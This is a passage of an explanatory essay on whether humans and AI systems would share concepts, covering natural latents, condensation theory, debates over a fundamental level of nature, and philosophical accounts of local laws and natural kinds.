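Scientific discoveries can violate the assumption that both agents make the same predictions. A chemist who thinks water is an element and one who thinks it is H₂O will predict different results when an electric current passes through it. If those results are part of X₁ or X₂, the agreement condition fails and the theorem no longer applies, although it seems obvious that both chemists mean the same stuff by "water".

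One remedy is to choose X₁ and X₂ more narrowly. The chemists can agree about how water looks, when it freezes and whether it puts out a fire, and a natural latent over those observations would survive the discovery. But theories rarely agree exactly, even about everyday observations, and a more capable AI would presumably predict nearly everything a little better than people do. An agent can also change the probabilities by acting on the world. The remedy therefore largely depends on whether approximate agreement is enough.

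Translation isn't guaranteed when two agents' models only nearly agree, as *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows with a counterexample. A channel takes in a million random bits, X₁, and puts out a million bits, X₂. Alice is almost certain that the channel copies its input perfectly, but allows a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance that the output is unrelated noise. Bob has these probabilities reversed. About 50 bits of evidence would move either of them to the other's view, which is tiny compared with the million bits in the message. Yet Alice's natural latent is the entire message, while Bob's is empty. Each latent satisfies the conditions for a natural latent in its own agent's model to within about a billionth of a bit, but Bob's contains none of the information in Alice's.

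One reader doubted that this is a flaw. A single experiment can settle which of two theories of the brain is right, and researchers who read about it should then reorganise their concepts, even if the paper reporting it is short. This objection seems correct, since Alice and Bob do have very different ideas of what the channel is. But it means that a small divergence between two agents' predictions doesn't guarantee that their concepts match, and that kind of guarantee might have been most useful to an alignment plan.

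Alice and Bob can partly repair the problem by constructing their latents differently, randomly redrawing each part of the data from the distribution implied by the other part. They still disagree about which values of the latent are likely, but they agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the message. This construction also yields a general bound, which gets worse as the number of observed parts grows.

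Another repair requires the agents to share data rather than a probability distribution. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* (2024) describes a customer who points at an unfamiliar drink and a bartender who points at a picture of it on the menu. Both consider every possible program behind their observations, as AIXI does, and they understand each other after one exchange. This algorithmic version of natural latents replaces entropy with the length of the shortest program that outputs some data. According to Wentworth and Lorell, the result does hold under approximate agreement. However, no general method can find the shortest program, and the lengths depend somewhat on the programming language.

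### Concepts with noise in them

Redundancy requires that you can determine the latent from each part of the world alone, which excludes many ordinary quantities. A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) suggested the example of a bathroom where the temperature affects whether the mirror fogs up and whether someone has goosebumps. Suppose that once you know the temperature, seeing the mirror doesn't help you predict the goosebumps, or the reverse. Even if we also suppose that once you have seen either one, seeing the other doesn't help you estimate the temperature, you still can't determine the exact temperature from a foggy mirror.

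Wentworth and Lorell call the temperature in this example a *stochastic* natural latent. It mediates and satisfies a looser form of redundancy, in which someone who has seen one part learns almost nothing more about the latent from the other. A latent that each part nearly determines is a *deterministic* natural latent. Stochastic latents are easier to find in data, because researchers can look for three variables where each mediates between the other two. But the guarantee is weaker, because Alice's latent can then be computed from Bob's only by adding some independent noise, as *Minimal motivation of natural latents* explains.

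If every stochastic natural latent implied that a deterministic one exists, researchers could search for the stochastic kind, which is easier to find, and still get the stronger guarantee of the deterministic kind. In the bathroom example, the deterministic latent would be roughly whether the temperature is in the range where the mirror fogs. Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof of this implication in August 2025, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a fatal flaw in it.

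A year later, Lorell proved the result with the help of AI models in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (2026). He wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. For any two observables with finitely many values, there is a deterministic latent whose errors add up to at most C times the total errors of any stochastic latent. Contributors have since reduced C from Lorell's 1,771 to 96 and extended the theorem to any number of observables, with a bound that depends on how many there are.

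The size of C matters in practice. If a stochastic latent has total errors of 0.01 bits, the original constant guarantees a deterministic latent with errors of at most 17.7 bits, a bound that is useless for most small examples. With C = 96, the bound is 0.96 bits. Numerical experiments suggest that the true constant is close to 2, which would lower the bound to about 0.02 bits, and one contributor has shown that the constant can't be below 1.948.

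### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable, but people and AIs use many concepts at once, some more general than others. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* deals with whole systems of concepts. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory with the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and the clerks keep the answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with every question it helps to answer, and a clerk has to fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The aim is to fetch as few pages as possible.

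Suppose questions about fluids need 30 pages of their own and questions about animal populations need 25, and that both also need the same 20 pages on differential equations. The clerks could organise the notebooks in several ways:

| Arrangement | Pages fetched for fluids | Pages fetched for populations | Pages fetched for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One big notebook | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Two notebooks, each with its own copy of the equations | 50 | 45 | 95 |
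| Three notebooks, one of them on equations | 50 | 45 | 75 |

The third arrangement is at least as good as the others for every visitor, and it puts differential equations in a separate notebook. Ordinary compression minimises only the total length, so the one big notebook would be enough for that purpose.

In the probabilistic version, notebooks become latent variables and entropy replaces page counts. The score for a set of questions is the sum of the entropies of the relevant latents, each conditional on the more general latents above it. No system can score below the entropy of the answers, and a *perfect condensation* reaches that minimum for every set of questions. Eisenstat proved that if two agents have perfect condensations for the same questions, their concepts correspond, in that each latent, together with the more general ones above it, carries the same information in both systems.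 He also proved a version for imperfect scores, in which some of the information may be in neighbouring concepts instead.

*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) gives an example with 36 points on a plane, arranged in four clusters that form two groups. One model predicts each point from all the previous ones. It scores perfectly on the full set of points but very badly on a question about one late point, because answering it requires all the earlier points. A person would probably choose separate variables for the centre of each group, the centre of each cluster and the shape of the clusters, and a model with those variables does much better for most sets of points.

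Gillen and Chiang show that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's theorem. Any approximate natural latent yields a condensation with at most twice the error. Conversely, one good condensation yields many natural latents, but in general these satisfy a weaker redundancy condition, in which all but one of the parts together determine the latent.

The theories share some weaknesses. In a perfect condensation, any single answer must determine every latent that contributes to it, so the slightly noisy copied bit rules out an exact solution here too. Demski adds that some data has no good condensation, even approximately. Condensation also doesn't account for how much computation is needed, and fetching every notebook with a matching tag isn't a very realistic model of thought.

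Condensation, like natural latents, starts from a few variables the agents already share (Demski 2026, *Condensation and relevance*). In condensation, these variables are the questions. According to Demski, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective and wants to explain what agents share without assuming there is one correct way to represent the world. The mathematics still produces a correct set of concepts, up to renaming, whenever its conditions hold, but the set is correct for those particular questions. An AI that needed answers to very different questions could organise its knowledge equally well and have no notebook for ours.

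In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat tries to make the conditions more realistic by allowing a latent to be recoverable only from a large enough group of the variables it influences. In his example, many dice have unknown biases, and each observation is the sum of the rolls of two dice. The biases can be recovered only from many sums together. If each die contributes to a sufficiently different set of observations, two agents who both model the sums well should have concepts that match one to one.

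Concepts match less well when they are close in scale. The position of a tree and the shape of one of its branches influence overlapping parts of a picture, and it may be unclear which information belongs to which concept. Eisenstat's simplest case is a random walk, a path in which each step goes up or down at random. One agent might summarise the path by its height at certain moments, and another by its height at different moments, with neither choice being better. Each height in one summary can be estimated well from a few heights in the other, but none has an exact counterpart.

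A harder case is the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. Near a critical temperature, it forms patches of every size, with smaller patches inside larger ones. Two physicists could group the magnets into larger units in different ways, and nobody yet knows how closely their concepts would have to correspond under Eisenstat's theorem. The model has an obvious lowest level, the individual magnets, but its concepts are hard to match because there is no gap between one scale and the next.

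## Whether nature has a lowest level, and what is real if it has none

The Ising model has a lowest level because the physicists who invented it gave it one. Philosophers can't stipulate whether the real world has one, so they have looked for evidence in the history of physics and in the idea of dependence.

### What the history of physics supports

On the usual picture, nature has levels, including a lowest one, and only the things at the lowest level are fully real. Schaffer accepts that there are levels but doubts that there is a lowest one. He argues that the only serious evidence for a lowest level would be that physics is heading towards a complete theory, that this theory will be about particles, and that those particles will have no parts. He thinks current evidence supports none of these three claims.

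Physicists have a poor record of predicting when they will have a complete theory. Albert Michelson thought in 1894 that most of the underlying principles had probably been established. Max Born reportedly declared in 1928 that "physics, as we know it, will be over in six months". In 1979 Stephen Hawking expected theoretical physics to be finished by the end of the century, based on a theory that is now defunct. Meanwhile, physicists found that atoms contain electrons and nuclei, that nuclei contain protons and neutrons, and that protons and neutrons contain quarks.

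A complete theory might also describe fields rather than particles, and fields have ever smaller parts. Even a complete theory of particles wouldn't show that the particles have no parts. Blaise Pascal imagined that every speck of matter contains a miniature universe with its own sun and planets, and that the specks in that universe contain further universes. If the same laws held in all of them, one theory could cover everything even though there would be no smallest thing.

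Schaffer concludes that people should suspend judgement. James Ladyman and Don Ross go further in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). They see inductive grounds for denying that there is a fundamental level, because every candidate so far has turned out not to be one (quoted in Schrenk 2009).

That seems too strong. If nature had exactly eight levels, physicists who had worked down through seven would have been wrong every time they announced they had reached the last one, just as they would be if the levels never ended. The record is a good reason to distrust anyone who says the current theory is final, but it doesn't show whether there is a lowest level far below or none. Ladyman has since described the book's position more modestly, saying that there might be a fundamental level but metaphysicians shouldn't assume one.

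Schaffer also argues that the lack of a lowest level would change what counts as real. Some philosophers hold that only the smallest things cause anything, so minds and tables cause nothing. If there were no smallest things, the same reasoning would deny causal power to every level, because each has a smaller level below it, and nothing would cause anything. But things do cause other things. So in such a world causes would exist at every level, and molecules, minds and mountains would be equally real.

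Callender (2001), in *Why Be a Fundamentalist*, replied to an early version of this argument. He denies that a fundamental level would make the rest of nature less real, and he thinks an infinite hierarchy can't support Schaffer's conclusion. He seems right about the first point, and Schaffer nearly agrees, since Schaffer ends by saying that his own reality doesn't depend on whether quarks have parts. If so, mountains are real whether or not nature has a lowest level, and imagining that it has none only makes it easier to spot the flaw in the argument against their reality.

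### Arguments for a foundation

Philosophers who believe in a fundamental level often say that existence has to come from somewhere. If every object gets its existence from its parts, and those parts get theirs from their own parts, then without a last set of parts existence would be "infinitely deferred, never achieved", as Schaffer put it several years after he argued for neutrality. By then he was defending the view that the whole cosmos is fundamental and that its parts depend on it. On that view, matter could divide forever and still have the cosmos as its foundation.

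The philosopher Einar Bohn replies that dependence is more like a relation in arithmetic than a physical process that has to start somewhere, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Every integer is one more than the integer before it, and no first integer is needed to start the series. The encyclopedia says it is very difficult to give a proper argument for a foundation that goes beyond the original intuition, which is more like an axiom.

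Some endless chains of dependence rest on a foundation. In the mathematical sense, dependence is *well-founded* if every non-empty collection of things has a member that depends on nothing else in the collection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphysical Foundationalism and the Well-Foundedness of Grounding* describes a world with one fundamental thing, F, and an endless series of other things. E₁ depends on E₀.₅, which depends on E₀.₂₅, and so on, and all of them ultimately depend on F. The Es have no such member, so dependence in this world is not well-founded, even though F supports everything else.

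Even if matter divides forever, something could still be fundamental. To prove that nothing is fundamental, someone would have to find a thing that no collection of fundamental things fully accounts for.

Another argument for a lowest level comes from the physicist Steven Weinberg, who observed that explanations in physics have been converging and took this as a sign that there is a final theory. Schaffer answers that the physicists who expect a final theory don't agree on what it will contain. He adds that endless division has an explanatory advantage, because we could then explain how each thing works in terms of its parts.

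A unified theory doesn't require nature to have a lowest level. The philosopher Tuomas Tahko describes a world that stands on four elephants, which stand on a turtle, which stands on two camels, which stand on four elephants, and so on. The supports never end, but because the pattern repeats, one sentence can describe them all. Schaffer grants that for prediction, a theory like this would be as good as the end of science, since the lower levels would hold no surprises.

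### Why small details drop out

Physicists can make excellent predictions without knowing what is at the lowest level. An *effective theory* works over a certain range of scales and leaves out what happens at shorter distances.

Gravity gives a simple example. Two one-kilogram weights ten centimetres apart pull a marble in line with them slightly harder than a single two-kilogram weight at their midpoint would. When the marble is one metre from the midpoint, the difference is about 0.75%. At ten metres it is about 0.0075%, so the arrangement of the weights matters a hundred times less at ten times the distance.

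Something similar happens with particles, where it takes higher energies to probe shorter distances. In 1934 Enrico Fermi explained a kind of radioactive decay by supposing that four particles meet at a single point. In fact a heavy particle, the W boson, passes between them. The strength of this exchange is proportional to

1/(M² − q²) = (1/M²) × (1 + q²/M² + …)

where M is the mass of the W boson and q measures the energy and momentum it carries, in the same units. When a neutron decays, q is roughly 80,000 times smaller than M, so the second term changes the result by less than one part in a billion. Fermi needed only the constant in front, which he could get from experiments. The W boson affected his predictions through the value of that one number.

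The *renormalisation group* is a method for working out which details fade in this way. A physicist averages over the finest details of a system, rescales the result so that it can be compared with the original, calculates how the numbers in the theory have changed, and then repeats the process.

Adding random quantities is a simple example of the method. Suppose we record how much longer or shorter than average each wait for a Geiger counter click is, in units that make the typical deviation 1. We add two of these deviations and divide by √2, which keeps the typical deviation at 1. We then combine two of the results in the same way, and repeat the process.

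| Waits combined | Typical deviation | Lopsidedness (skewness) | Weight of the extremes (excess kurtosis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 0.063 | 0.006 |
| about a million | 1 | 0.002 | 0.000006 |

Combined rolls of a die would form the same bell curve. Someone who saw only the combined results could predict them very well, but couldn't tell whether they came from a die or a Geiger counter.

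In a quantum field theory, the numbers that change are the strengths of the interactions. Butterfield (2014), in *Reduction, Emergence and Renormalization*, describes how physicists learned in the late 1940s to handle the infinities in their calculations, but only for a special class of theories, the renormalisable ones. It seemed very lucky that such theories fitted the experiments. Between 1965 and 1975, Kenneth Wilson and others explained that whatever other interactions exist at very high energies, their effects shrink so quickly at lower energies that particle accelerators can't detect them. Many different deeper theories would therefore look renormalisable to physicists at the energies they can test.

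In 1993 Tian Yu Cao and Silvan Schweber drew from this the philosophical conclusion that physics is a tower of largely independent theories, each with its own entities, and that new physics appears whenever one moves to a sufficiently smaller scale.

Even if nature has endless lower levels, they wouldn't have to change the predictions of higher-level theories much. Suppose new physics appears at every tenfold reduction in distance, and its effect on some large-scale prediction is proportional to the square of that distance. The corrections are then 1/100, 1/10,000, 1/1,000,000 and so on, which add up to 1/99, barely more than the first correction alone.

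But this only shows that an endless series of levels is possible. If the lower levels have almost no effect on the higher ones, then the success of theories about the higher levels is almost no evidence of how many levels there are. The physicist Howard Georgi, who had raised the possibility of endless levels, thought it unlikely because he expected quantum field theory itself to break down below about 10⁻³⁵ metres, where physicists don't yet know how to combine it with gravity.

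Butterfield also rejects the anti-reductionist lesson that Cao and Schweber drew. The renormalisation group lets physicists deduce how a theory behaves at low energies from how it behaves at high ones, and he counts each such deduction as a reduction. The low-energy behaviour can be new and still follow from the high-energy behaviour. This seems right as far as it goes. A theory can be autonomous in the sense that people can use it while ignoring the level below, even when that level explains it.

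Small details don't always fade. A change to one molecule of DNA can give someone's children a hereditary disease. The method shows that details drop out of particular quantities, but not who picks those quantities.

### Patterns without a bottom

In 1991 the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way to decide what is real without finding the smallest things. He wanted to defend the reality of beliefs, which nobody can point to in the brain. His main example was John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on turns on or stays on, a cell with exactly two keeps its state, and all remaining cells turn off or stay off. One arrangement of five "on" cells, called a glider, reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps.

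Suppose a grid of a million cells contains a single glider. To find out where it will be after 1,000 steps, you could apply the rule to every cell at every step, which takes a billion updates. Or you could use the fact that a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, and move it 250 cells. Listing the state of every cell takes a million bits, while giving the glider's position takes about 20, plus a few more for its shape and direction. Gliders are real patterns in Dennett's sense because describing and predicting the grid without them takes far more bits and computation.

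Ladyman and Ross turned the idea into an account of everything that exists. They say that to be real is to be a real pattern. Such a pattern must be *projectible*, meaning that it supports predictions beyond the data in which someone found it. It must also compress information for an observer in some physically possible position, and be indispensable for tracking some feature of the world. Their definition doesn't specify what a pattern is made of, so each pattern could be made of further patterns, without end.

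In *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman warns that the Game of Life is a misleading example in some ways. It has an obvious lowest level, and its gliders appear in only one kind of data, whereas real objects tend to appear in several. The last sceptics accepted atoms after Jean Perrin counted them by completely different methods and got matching numbers. This agreement between methods resembles the redundancy condition on natural latents, which requires that separate parts of the world each reveal the same thing. Compression in science also loses information. The ideal gas laws use three quantities to describe a system with around 10²³, and get its behaviour only approximately right.

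On this view, what exists depends on the scale. Some of the clouds that astronomers call gas contain fewer atoms per cubic centimetre than the best vacuum ever produced in a laboratory. They still count as gas because a cloud light years across contains enough atoms, colliding over a long enough time, for pressure and temperature to be useful for describing it. The few atoms left in a small flask mostly hit the walls rather than each other.

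What counts as an object can depend on our purposes and definitions without being a matter of opinion. James Clerk Maxwell defined a particle as a body so small that the distances between its parts don't matter for the purpose at hand, so an astronomer calculating a planet's orbit can treat the planet as a particle. The astronomer chooses the purpose, but whether the calculation works isn't up to them. Similarly, the number of tectonic plates depends on how geologists define a plate, but they all agree about the major ones.

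Ladyman and Ross still give physics a special authority. They hold that a hypothesis from another science is wrong if it conflicts with fundamental physics, and never the other way round. Bursten, in *Anti-Fundamentalist Lessons for Scientific Representation from Scientific Metaphysics*, sides with critics such as Kenneth Waters, who denies that the world has any overall structure that spans all scales. Waters compares the world to Pittsburgh, which lacks the kind of street plan that makes Manhattan easy to navigate. He doesn't deny that the world has many local structures, just as Pittsburgh has streets. Two visitors could draw the same map of a neighbourhood without having a rule that works for the whole city.

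Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, uses patterns to relate one level to the next. On his account, a fluid is a pattern in the behaviour of its atoms, and it is real because theories that include it predict and explain so much. A small sealed box of fluid contains about 10²⁴ atoms, and it takes six times that many numbers to give all their positions and velocities. Fluid dynamics describes the same box with a few smooth functions, for quantities like density and temperature. It seems wrong to say that the fluid is identical to the atoms, because atoms are scattered through empty space and the fluid is continuous. But if the fluid is only a convenient fiction, then so are the atoms, because they emerge from quantum fields, which probably emerge from something deeper.

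For Ladyman and Ross, a real pattern connects a theory's objects with the phenomena, while for Wallace it connects them with the objects of a more detailed theory. Wallace's version requires a more detailed level beneath each pattern, but not a lowest level.

Wallace argues that much of the claim does not depend on anyone's interests, in reply to the possible objection that usefulness depends on who is asking. Given certain assumptions, it is a mathematical fact that the equations of fluid dynamics follow approximately from the equations for the atoms. How best to describe the mathematics in words is partly a matter of convenience. One physicist might treat the density at each point as basic and add it up to get the mass of a region, while another might treat the masses of regions as basic and calculate density from them. Both make the same predictions, and either can work out the other's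 quantities exactly. If human and machine concepts differed only in this way, translating between them would be easy.

### Objects that an agent builds

They might differ more deeply, because the world contains far more patterns than any one agent needs. Brian Cantwell Smith, an AI researcher, argued in *On the Origin of Objects* (1996) that agents construct the objects they think about instead of finding them ready-made. Ross (2023), in *A flexible, sloppy blob?*, asks whether this view could be a foundation for metaphysics.

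Smith wanted AI designers to avoid what he called inscription errors. If engineers make a system respond to faces by wiring in constraints about what a face is, they may say the system has the concept of a face when only they do. A system that worked out the concept from patterns of colour, contrast and shadow would have its own. Researchers risk the same error when they label part of a neural network "diamond" because it is active when diamonds are present.

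Agents can't construct whatever objects they like, because the objects have to help them get around in a world that already exists. Smith imagines a world like a set of tightly interlocking gears, in which every change instantly affects everything else, so nothing would be worth tracking separately. There would also be nothing worth tracking in a world where everything varied smoothly and uniformly.

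The actual world lies in between. In Ross's economic example, a pizzeria in Cork raising its prices affects other fast food nearby, hardly affects clothes in Dublin and doesn't affect Cape Town at all. But the price of very expensive seaside houses in Cork affects the price of similar houses in Cape Town. So a buyer has reason to distinguish pizza from houses as well as Cork from Cape Town. Smith calls the looseness of such connections "flex" and their unevenness "slop".

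Ross admires this account but rejects it as a foundation for metaphysics, which he thinks should explain how the sciences fit into one picture of the world. An AI might do best with objects that don't fit the laws of physics, much as mechanical engineers do well with rules that hold only near the surface of the Earth. Its success would show that those objects suited its tasks, but wouldn't establish the general structure of the world. Ross also complains that Smith leaves metaphysicians with almost nothing to do once they have warned engineers about inscription errors, whereas Ross's own programme with Ladyman has new work whenever physics changes.

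This last complaint isn't evidence that Smith is wrong. Even if Ross is right about metaphysics, an alignment researcher still has to deal with whatever objects the AI has constructed. Agents with different sensors and tasks could build different objects in response to the same flex and slop, and all of those objects could be useful without any being a mistake.

### The missing premise

If nature has no fundamental level, it does not follow that no abstraction is objective. That conclusion also requires the premise that a summary can be objective only if a fundamental level makes it so, and neither Schaffer's argument nor the physics of effective theories supports that premise. A few numbers summarise the air in a sealed room equally well whether or not its molecules can be divided into smaller parts without end.

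Even doubts about whether nature has levels at all don't establish the premise. In *There is no foundation to reality*, Thompson argues that people project the whole structure of levels onto the world to organise their explanations. But she adds that someone can take this view of the relation between chemistry and physics without doubting the chemical facts.

Whether a world has a lowest level is also independent of whether it has good summaries. A string of a billion random bits has an obvious lowest level, the bits, but almost certainly no description much shorter than the string. Pascal's worlds within worlds have no lowest level, yet a short description covers them all. A world in which small details never faded from any large-scale quantity would threaten objective abstractions, whether or not it had a lowest level.

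A better version of the argument concerns simplicity. How short a description is depends on the language, and a language could have a single word that applies to trees until 2030 and to lamp posts afterwards. The philosopher David Lewis wanted a standard in nature for which words are the right ones. He held that some properties are perfectly natural, and that others are more natural the more briefly one can define them in terms of these. If the perfectly natural properties belong to the fundamental level, a world without such a level lacks this standard, and it may be unclear why "tree" is a better concept than the one that switches to lamp posts in 2030.

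This difficulty is real but limited. If a dictionary between two languages takes 10,000 bits, the length of the shortest description of anything differs by at most about 10,000 bits between them. That difference hardly matters for a record of a billion bits, but it could easily change which of two short concepts has the shorter description.

A lowest level wouldn't help much with the concepts people care about. By Lewis's standard, a concept is more natural the shorter its definition in fundamental terms. "Electrically neutral lump" would have a fairly short definition in terms of quarks and electrons, so it would be a far more natural concept than "person", whose definition would be extremely long.

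## Laws and kinds that hold only under certain conditions

One concept could be better than another for reasons other than having a shorter definition. Pure water freezes at 0 °C at ordinary pressure, but salt water doesn't. Some philosophers think that nearly all laws and kinds are like this, in that something keeps them in place and they can fail where it is missing. Whether two agents share concepts would then depend partly on whether they share conditions, and heavily on whether agents in the same conditions would find the same laws and kinds.

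### Arrangements that produce laws

In *Nomological machines and the laws they produce*, a chapter of *The Dappled World*, Cartwright argues that laws come from *nomological machines*. A nomological machine is a stable arrangement of parts with stable capacities, and it behaves regularly when it runs repeatedly in a stable enough environment.

Her example is a planet orbiting the sun. The parts are two massive bodies that attract each other. If the attraction weakens with the square of the distance and nothing else disturbs the pair, the planet follows an ellipse, as Johannes Kepler found for Mars. This lack of disturbance is a kind of shielding, and real planets are only approximately shielded. Mercury's ellipse turns by about 0.16 degrees a century, mostly because other planets pull on it. So Kepler's law holds only *ceteris paribus*, or "other things being equal".

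A defender of universal laws might cite the discovery of Neptune. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers trusted Newton's law of gravity, looked for another planet and found one. Cartwright replies that their description of the machine had left out a body that was disturbing it. She agrees that masses attract each other in a huge variety of arrangements. But she considers this attraction a capacity, which produces different motions in different settings, rather than a regularity in how things move.

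Cartwright (1994), in *Fundamentalism vs the Patchwork of Laws*, borrows a harder case from the philosopher Otto Neurath, in which the wind carries a thousand-dollar bill across a square in Vienna. According to Newton's second law, the bill's acceleration is the total force on it divided by its mass. Physicists can calculate gravity's pull, but they have no model that assigns a force to the wind's effect on a crumpled piece of paper. Cartwright thinks the common reply, that the force exists anyway because wind consists of air molecules that hit the bill, assumes what it needs to prove. Aeroplanes don't settle the matter either, since engineers design them to fit existing models. In her view, the success of mechanics shows that it is true of the situations it can model, not that it covers everything that moves.

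Hoefer, in *For Fundamentalism*, answers that being unable to calculate with a law doesn't show that the law fails. Nobody can write down the full quantum equation for petrol exploding in a car engine, but the system is so complicated that we would expect this whether or not the equation holds there. For a hydrogen atom, physicists can solve Schrödinger's equation exactly. The allowed energies are −13.6/n² electronvolts, where n is 1, 2, 3 and so on. An electron that drops from n = 3 to n = 2 should therefore release 13.6 × (1/4 − 1/9) ≈ 1.89 electronvolts, and hydrogen does give off red light of that energy. If we considered only the capacity of opposite charges to attract, we would expect the electron to fall into the proton. Hoefer adds that a hydrogen atom in a laboratory is much the same as one in a living room, so the simplest assumption is that both obey the same law.

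Cartwright replied that different things influence the two atoms, and that the equation holds only where its terms can represent all the relevant influences. Hoefer thinks current quantum mechanics is only an approximation and puts his faith in the laws that will replace it. If no better laws were coming, he would have to admit that Cartwright's picture was more accurate.

Hoefer's argument about the banknote seems stronger than Cartwright's. A missing calculation isn't evidence against a law, and there is no obvious reason why air molecules that obey mechanics in a flask would stop obeying it in a city square. But the dispute doesn't matter much for shared concepts. Cartwright calls herself a realist about local knowledge, such as the fact that acorns grow into oaks, and on either view, two agents who study the same shielded arrangement should find the same regularity.

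They are more likely to disagree if they have worked with different arrangements. Pulses of light in an optical fibre normally spread until they blur together. In the right fibre, with a matching laser, a second effect narrows each pulse just enough to cancel the spreading. Someone who had seen only such fibres might think that all low-loss fibres keep pulses sharp.

### Many ways to sort the same trees

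Two agents could also accept each other's laws and still sort the world differently. In *Disorder*, Dupré (2025) restates his *promiscuous realism*, the view that there are many legitimate ways of dividing things into kinds, and that these kinds often overlap and are all real.

To a carpenter, cedar is a wood that resists rot and often repels moths. In Europe it generally comes from trees of the genus *Cedrus*, in the pine family. American carpenters also use eastern red cedar, which is a juniper, and western red cedar. Both of these trees belong to the cypress family, so a botanist interested in ancestry would group them together and put the European one elsewhere. The carpenter groups all three and leaves out many of their closer relatives. The carpenter's grouping better predicts how long a fence will last, while the botanist's better predicts genes.

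Even if only the botanist's kinds are scientific, biologists themselves use more than two dozen definitions of a species, based on ancestry, ecology, physiology or genetics. Dupré (1996), in *Promiscuous Realism*, was less hopeful than the philosopher Robert Wilson that they would settle on one. Dupré couldn't rule it out, but saw no good reason to expect evolutionary, ecological and anatomical classifications to pick out identical groups. He thought there might have been stronger reasons to expect this if populations were more isolated genetically. Plants in particular often hybridise. The Meyer lemon, for example, is a cross between a citron and a hybrid of a mandarin and a pomelo.

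If Dupré is right, two agents in the same forest will find the same kinds only if they have similar purposes. There are 115,975 ways to sort ten trees into groups. Most would be useless for prediction, but more than one would be useful.

The kinds can still be easy to translate. A botanist could define the carpenter's cedar with a short list of species, or by testing how planks hold up in the rain. But the botanist may never have needed the concept before. This is a bigger problem for a plan that searches for a human concept among those an AI already has than for a plan that builds a translation.

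*Grounded Functionality Account of Natural Kinds* (2019) also evaluates a classification by whether it serves its users' purposes, including practical ones, but requires that its success have a basis in the world. Agents with different purposes could still end up with different kinds.

### Kinds that something holds together

In the late 1980s the philosopher Richard Boyd proposed an account on which kinds depend less on who is sorting. A *homeostatic property cluster* is a group of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. No single property is essential, so a white tiger with three legs is still a tiger. In a species, the mechanisms include interbreeding, common ancestry and the way bodies develop. Boyd called the clusters homeostatic because these mechanisms resist change, somewhat as a thermostat does.

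Dog breeds show what happens when a mechanism stops. Suppose half the dogs in a large town are poodles and half are greyhounds, and that a coat gene and a leg gene, on different chromosomes, each have a poodle version and a greyhound version. As long as breeders control mating, anyone who knows which version of the coat gene a dog has can infer its version of the leg gene. Then the breeders stop, and the dogs mate at random.

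| Generations of random mating | Dogs with ancestors of only one breed | Correlation between the two genes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 12.5% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.25 |
| 10 | almost none | 0.002 |

After ten generations the town still has curly coats and long legs, but you can tell almost nothing about a dog's legs from its coat. At the start, the breed was a natural latent over the two genes, because either gene was enough to identify the breed and the breed explained all of the correlation between them. Now the genes are almost uncorrelated. On Boyd's account, the two breeds have stopped being kinds in this town, though there was no exact moment when this happened.

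Boyd's account therefore gives more reason than Dupré's to expect agreement. Two agents who examined enough of the original dogs would find the same two clusters even if one wanted dogs for hunting and the other wanted fur for knitting, because the breeders produced the clusters independently of the observers. But agreement isn't guaranteed, because an agent that could detect only one of the traits would miss the pattern, and Boyd thought that a kind is natural relative to a discipline's questions. Some social kinds also change when people learn how others classify them, so observing them can alter the mechanism.

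Slater (2015), in *Natural Kindness*, wants an account of kinds that also covers genes, proteins, cells and ecosystems, and drops the requirement of a mechanism. For Slater, a kind needs a *stable property cluster*, in which having some of the properties makes the others likely, even when circumstances change. For example, an electron's charge, mass and spin reliably occur together, although no known mechanism holds them together.

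Suppose when the breeders retire, someone moves the poodles to one island and the greyhounds to another. Isolation now keeps each breed's traits together, as the breeders did before. Anyone who accepts Boyd's account has to decide whether a kind can survive a change of mechanism, while Slater's account requires only that the traits stay together stably. In the town, by contrast, the correlation is still perfect in the first generation, but it isn't stable because it is about to fall. Two agents in the same conditions would have the same stable clusters to choose from, but they might care about different kinds of stability. A vet may need a cluster to last for one dog's lifetime, while an evolutionary biologist may need it to last for a million years.

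These accounts may suit different subjects. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* uses chemical elements to illustrate the view that kinds have essences, species to illustrate property clusters, and psychiatric categories to illustrate promiscuous realism. If the examples are representative, an AI would be much more likely to share people's concept of carbon than their concept of depression.

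### How far a local law reaches

If laws hold only under certain conditions, it helps to know how much those conditions can change before the laws fail. Gómez Sánchez's *Crystallized Regularities* discusses a test proposed by James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock, who call a generalisation *invariant* if it would still hold when someone intervened to change the quantities it connects.

Suppose a spring needs two newtons of force for each centimetre of stretch. If someone pulls with ten newtons instead of four, the law correctly predicts a stretch of five centimetres instead of two. If they pull hard enough, the spring deforms permanently and the law fails. The law is invariant over a range of forces, and a law with a wider range is more useful for planning.

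Sandra Mitchell also treats stability as a matter of degree, but she takes background conditions into account. Gregor Mendel's law of segregation gives each of an organism's two copies of a gene a 50% chance of being passed to each offspring. A few species have genes that are passed on more often than that, so the law has exceptions, but it holds under far more conditions than a coincidence like "all the coins in my pocket are silver". The genetic code is a more striking example, which Francis Crick suggested was a "frozen accident", chemically arbitrary at first but stable once established.

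Two agents who could make the same interventions should find that a law fails under the same conditions, but agents may differ in what they can do. The number of nails a Soviet factory made stopped being a good guide to its usefulness once planners rewarded that number. A powerful AI could similarly push many human generalisations outside the range in which people have found them reliable, even if it had learned exactly the same generalisations.

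### Laws that change or emerge

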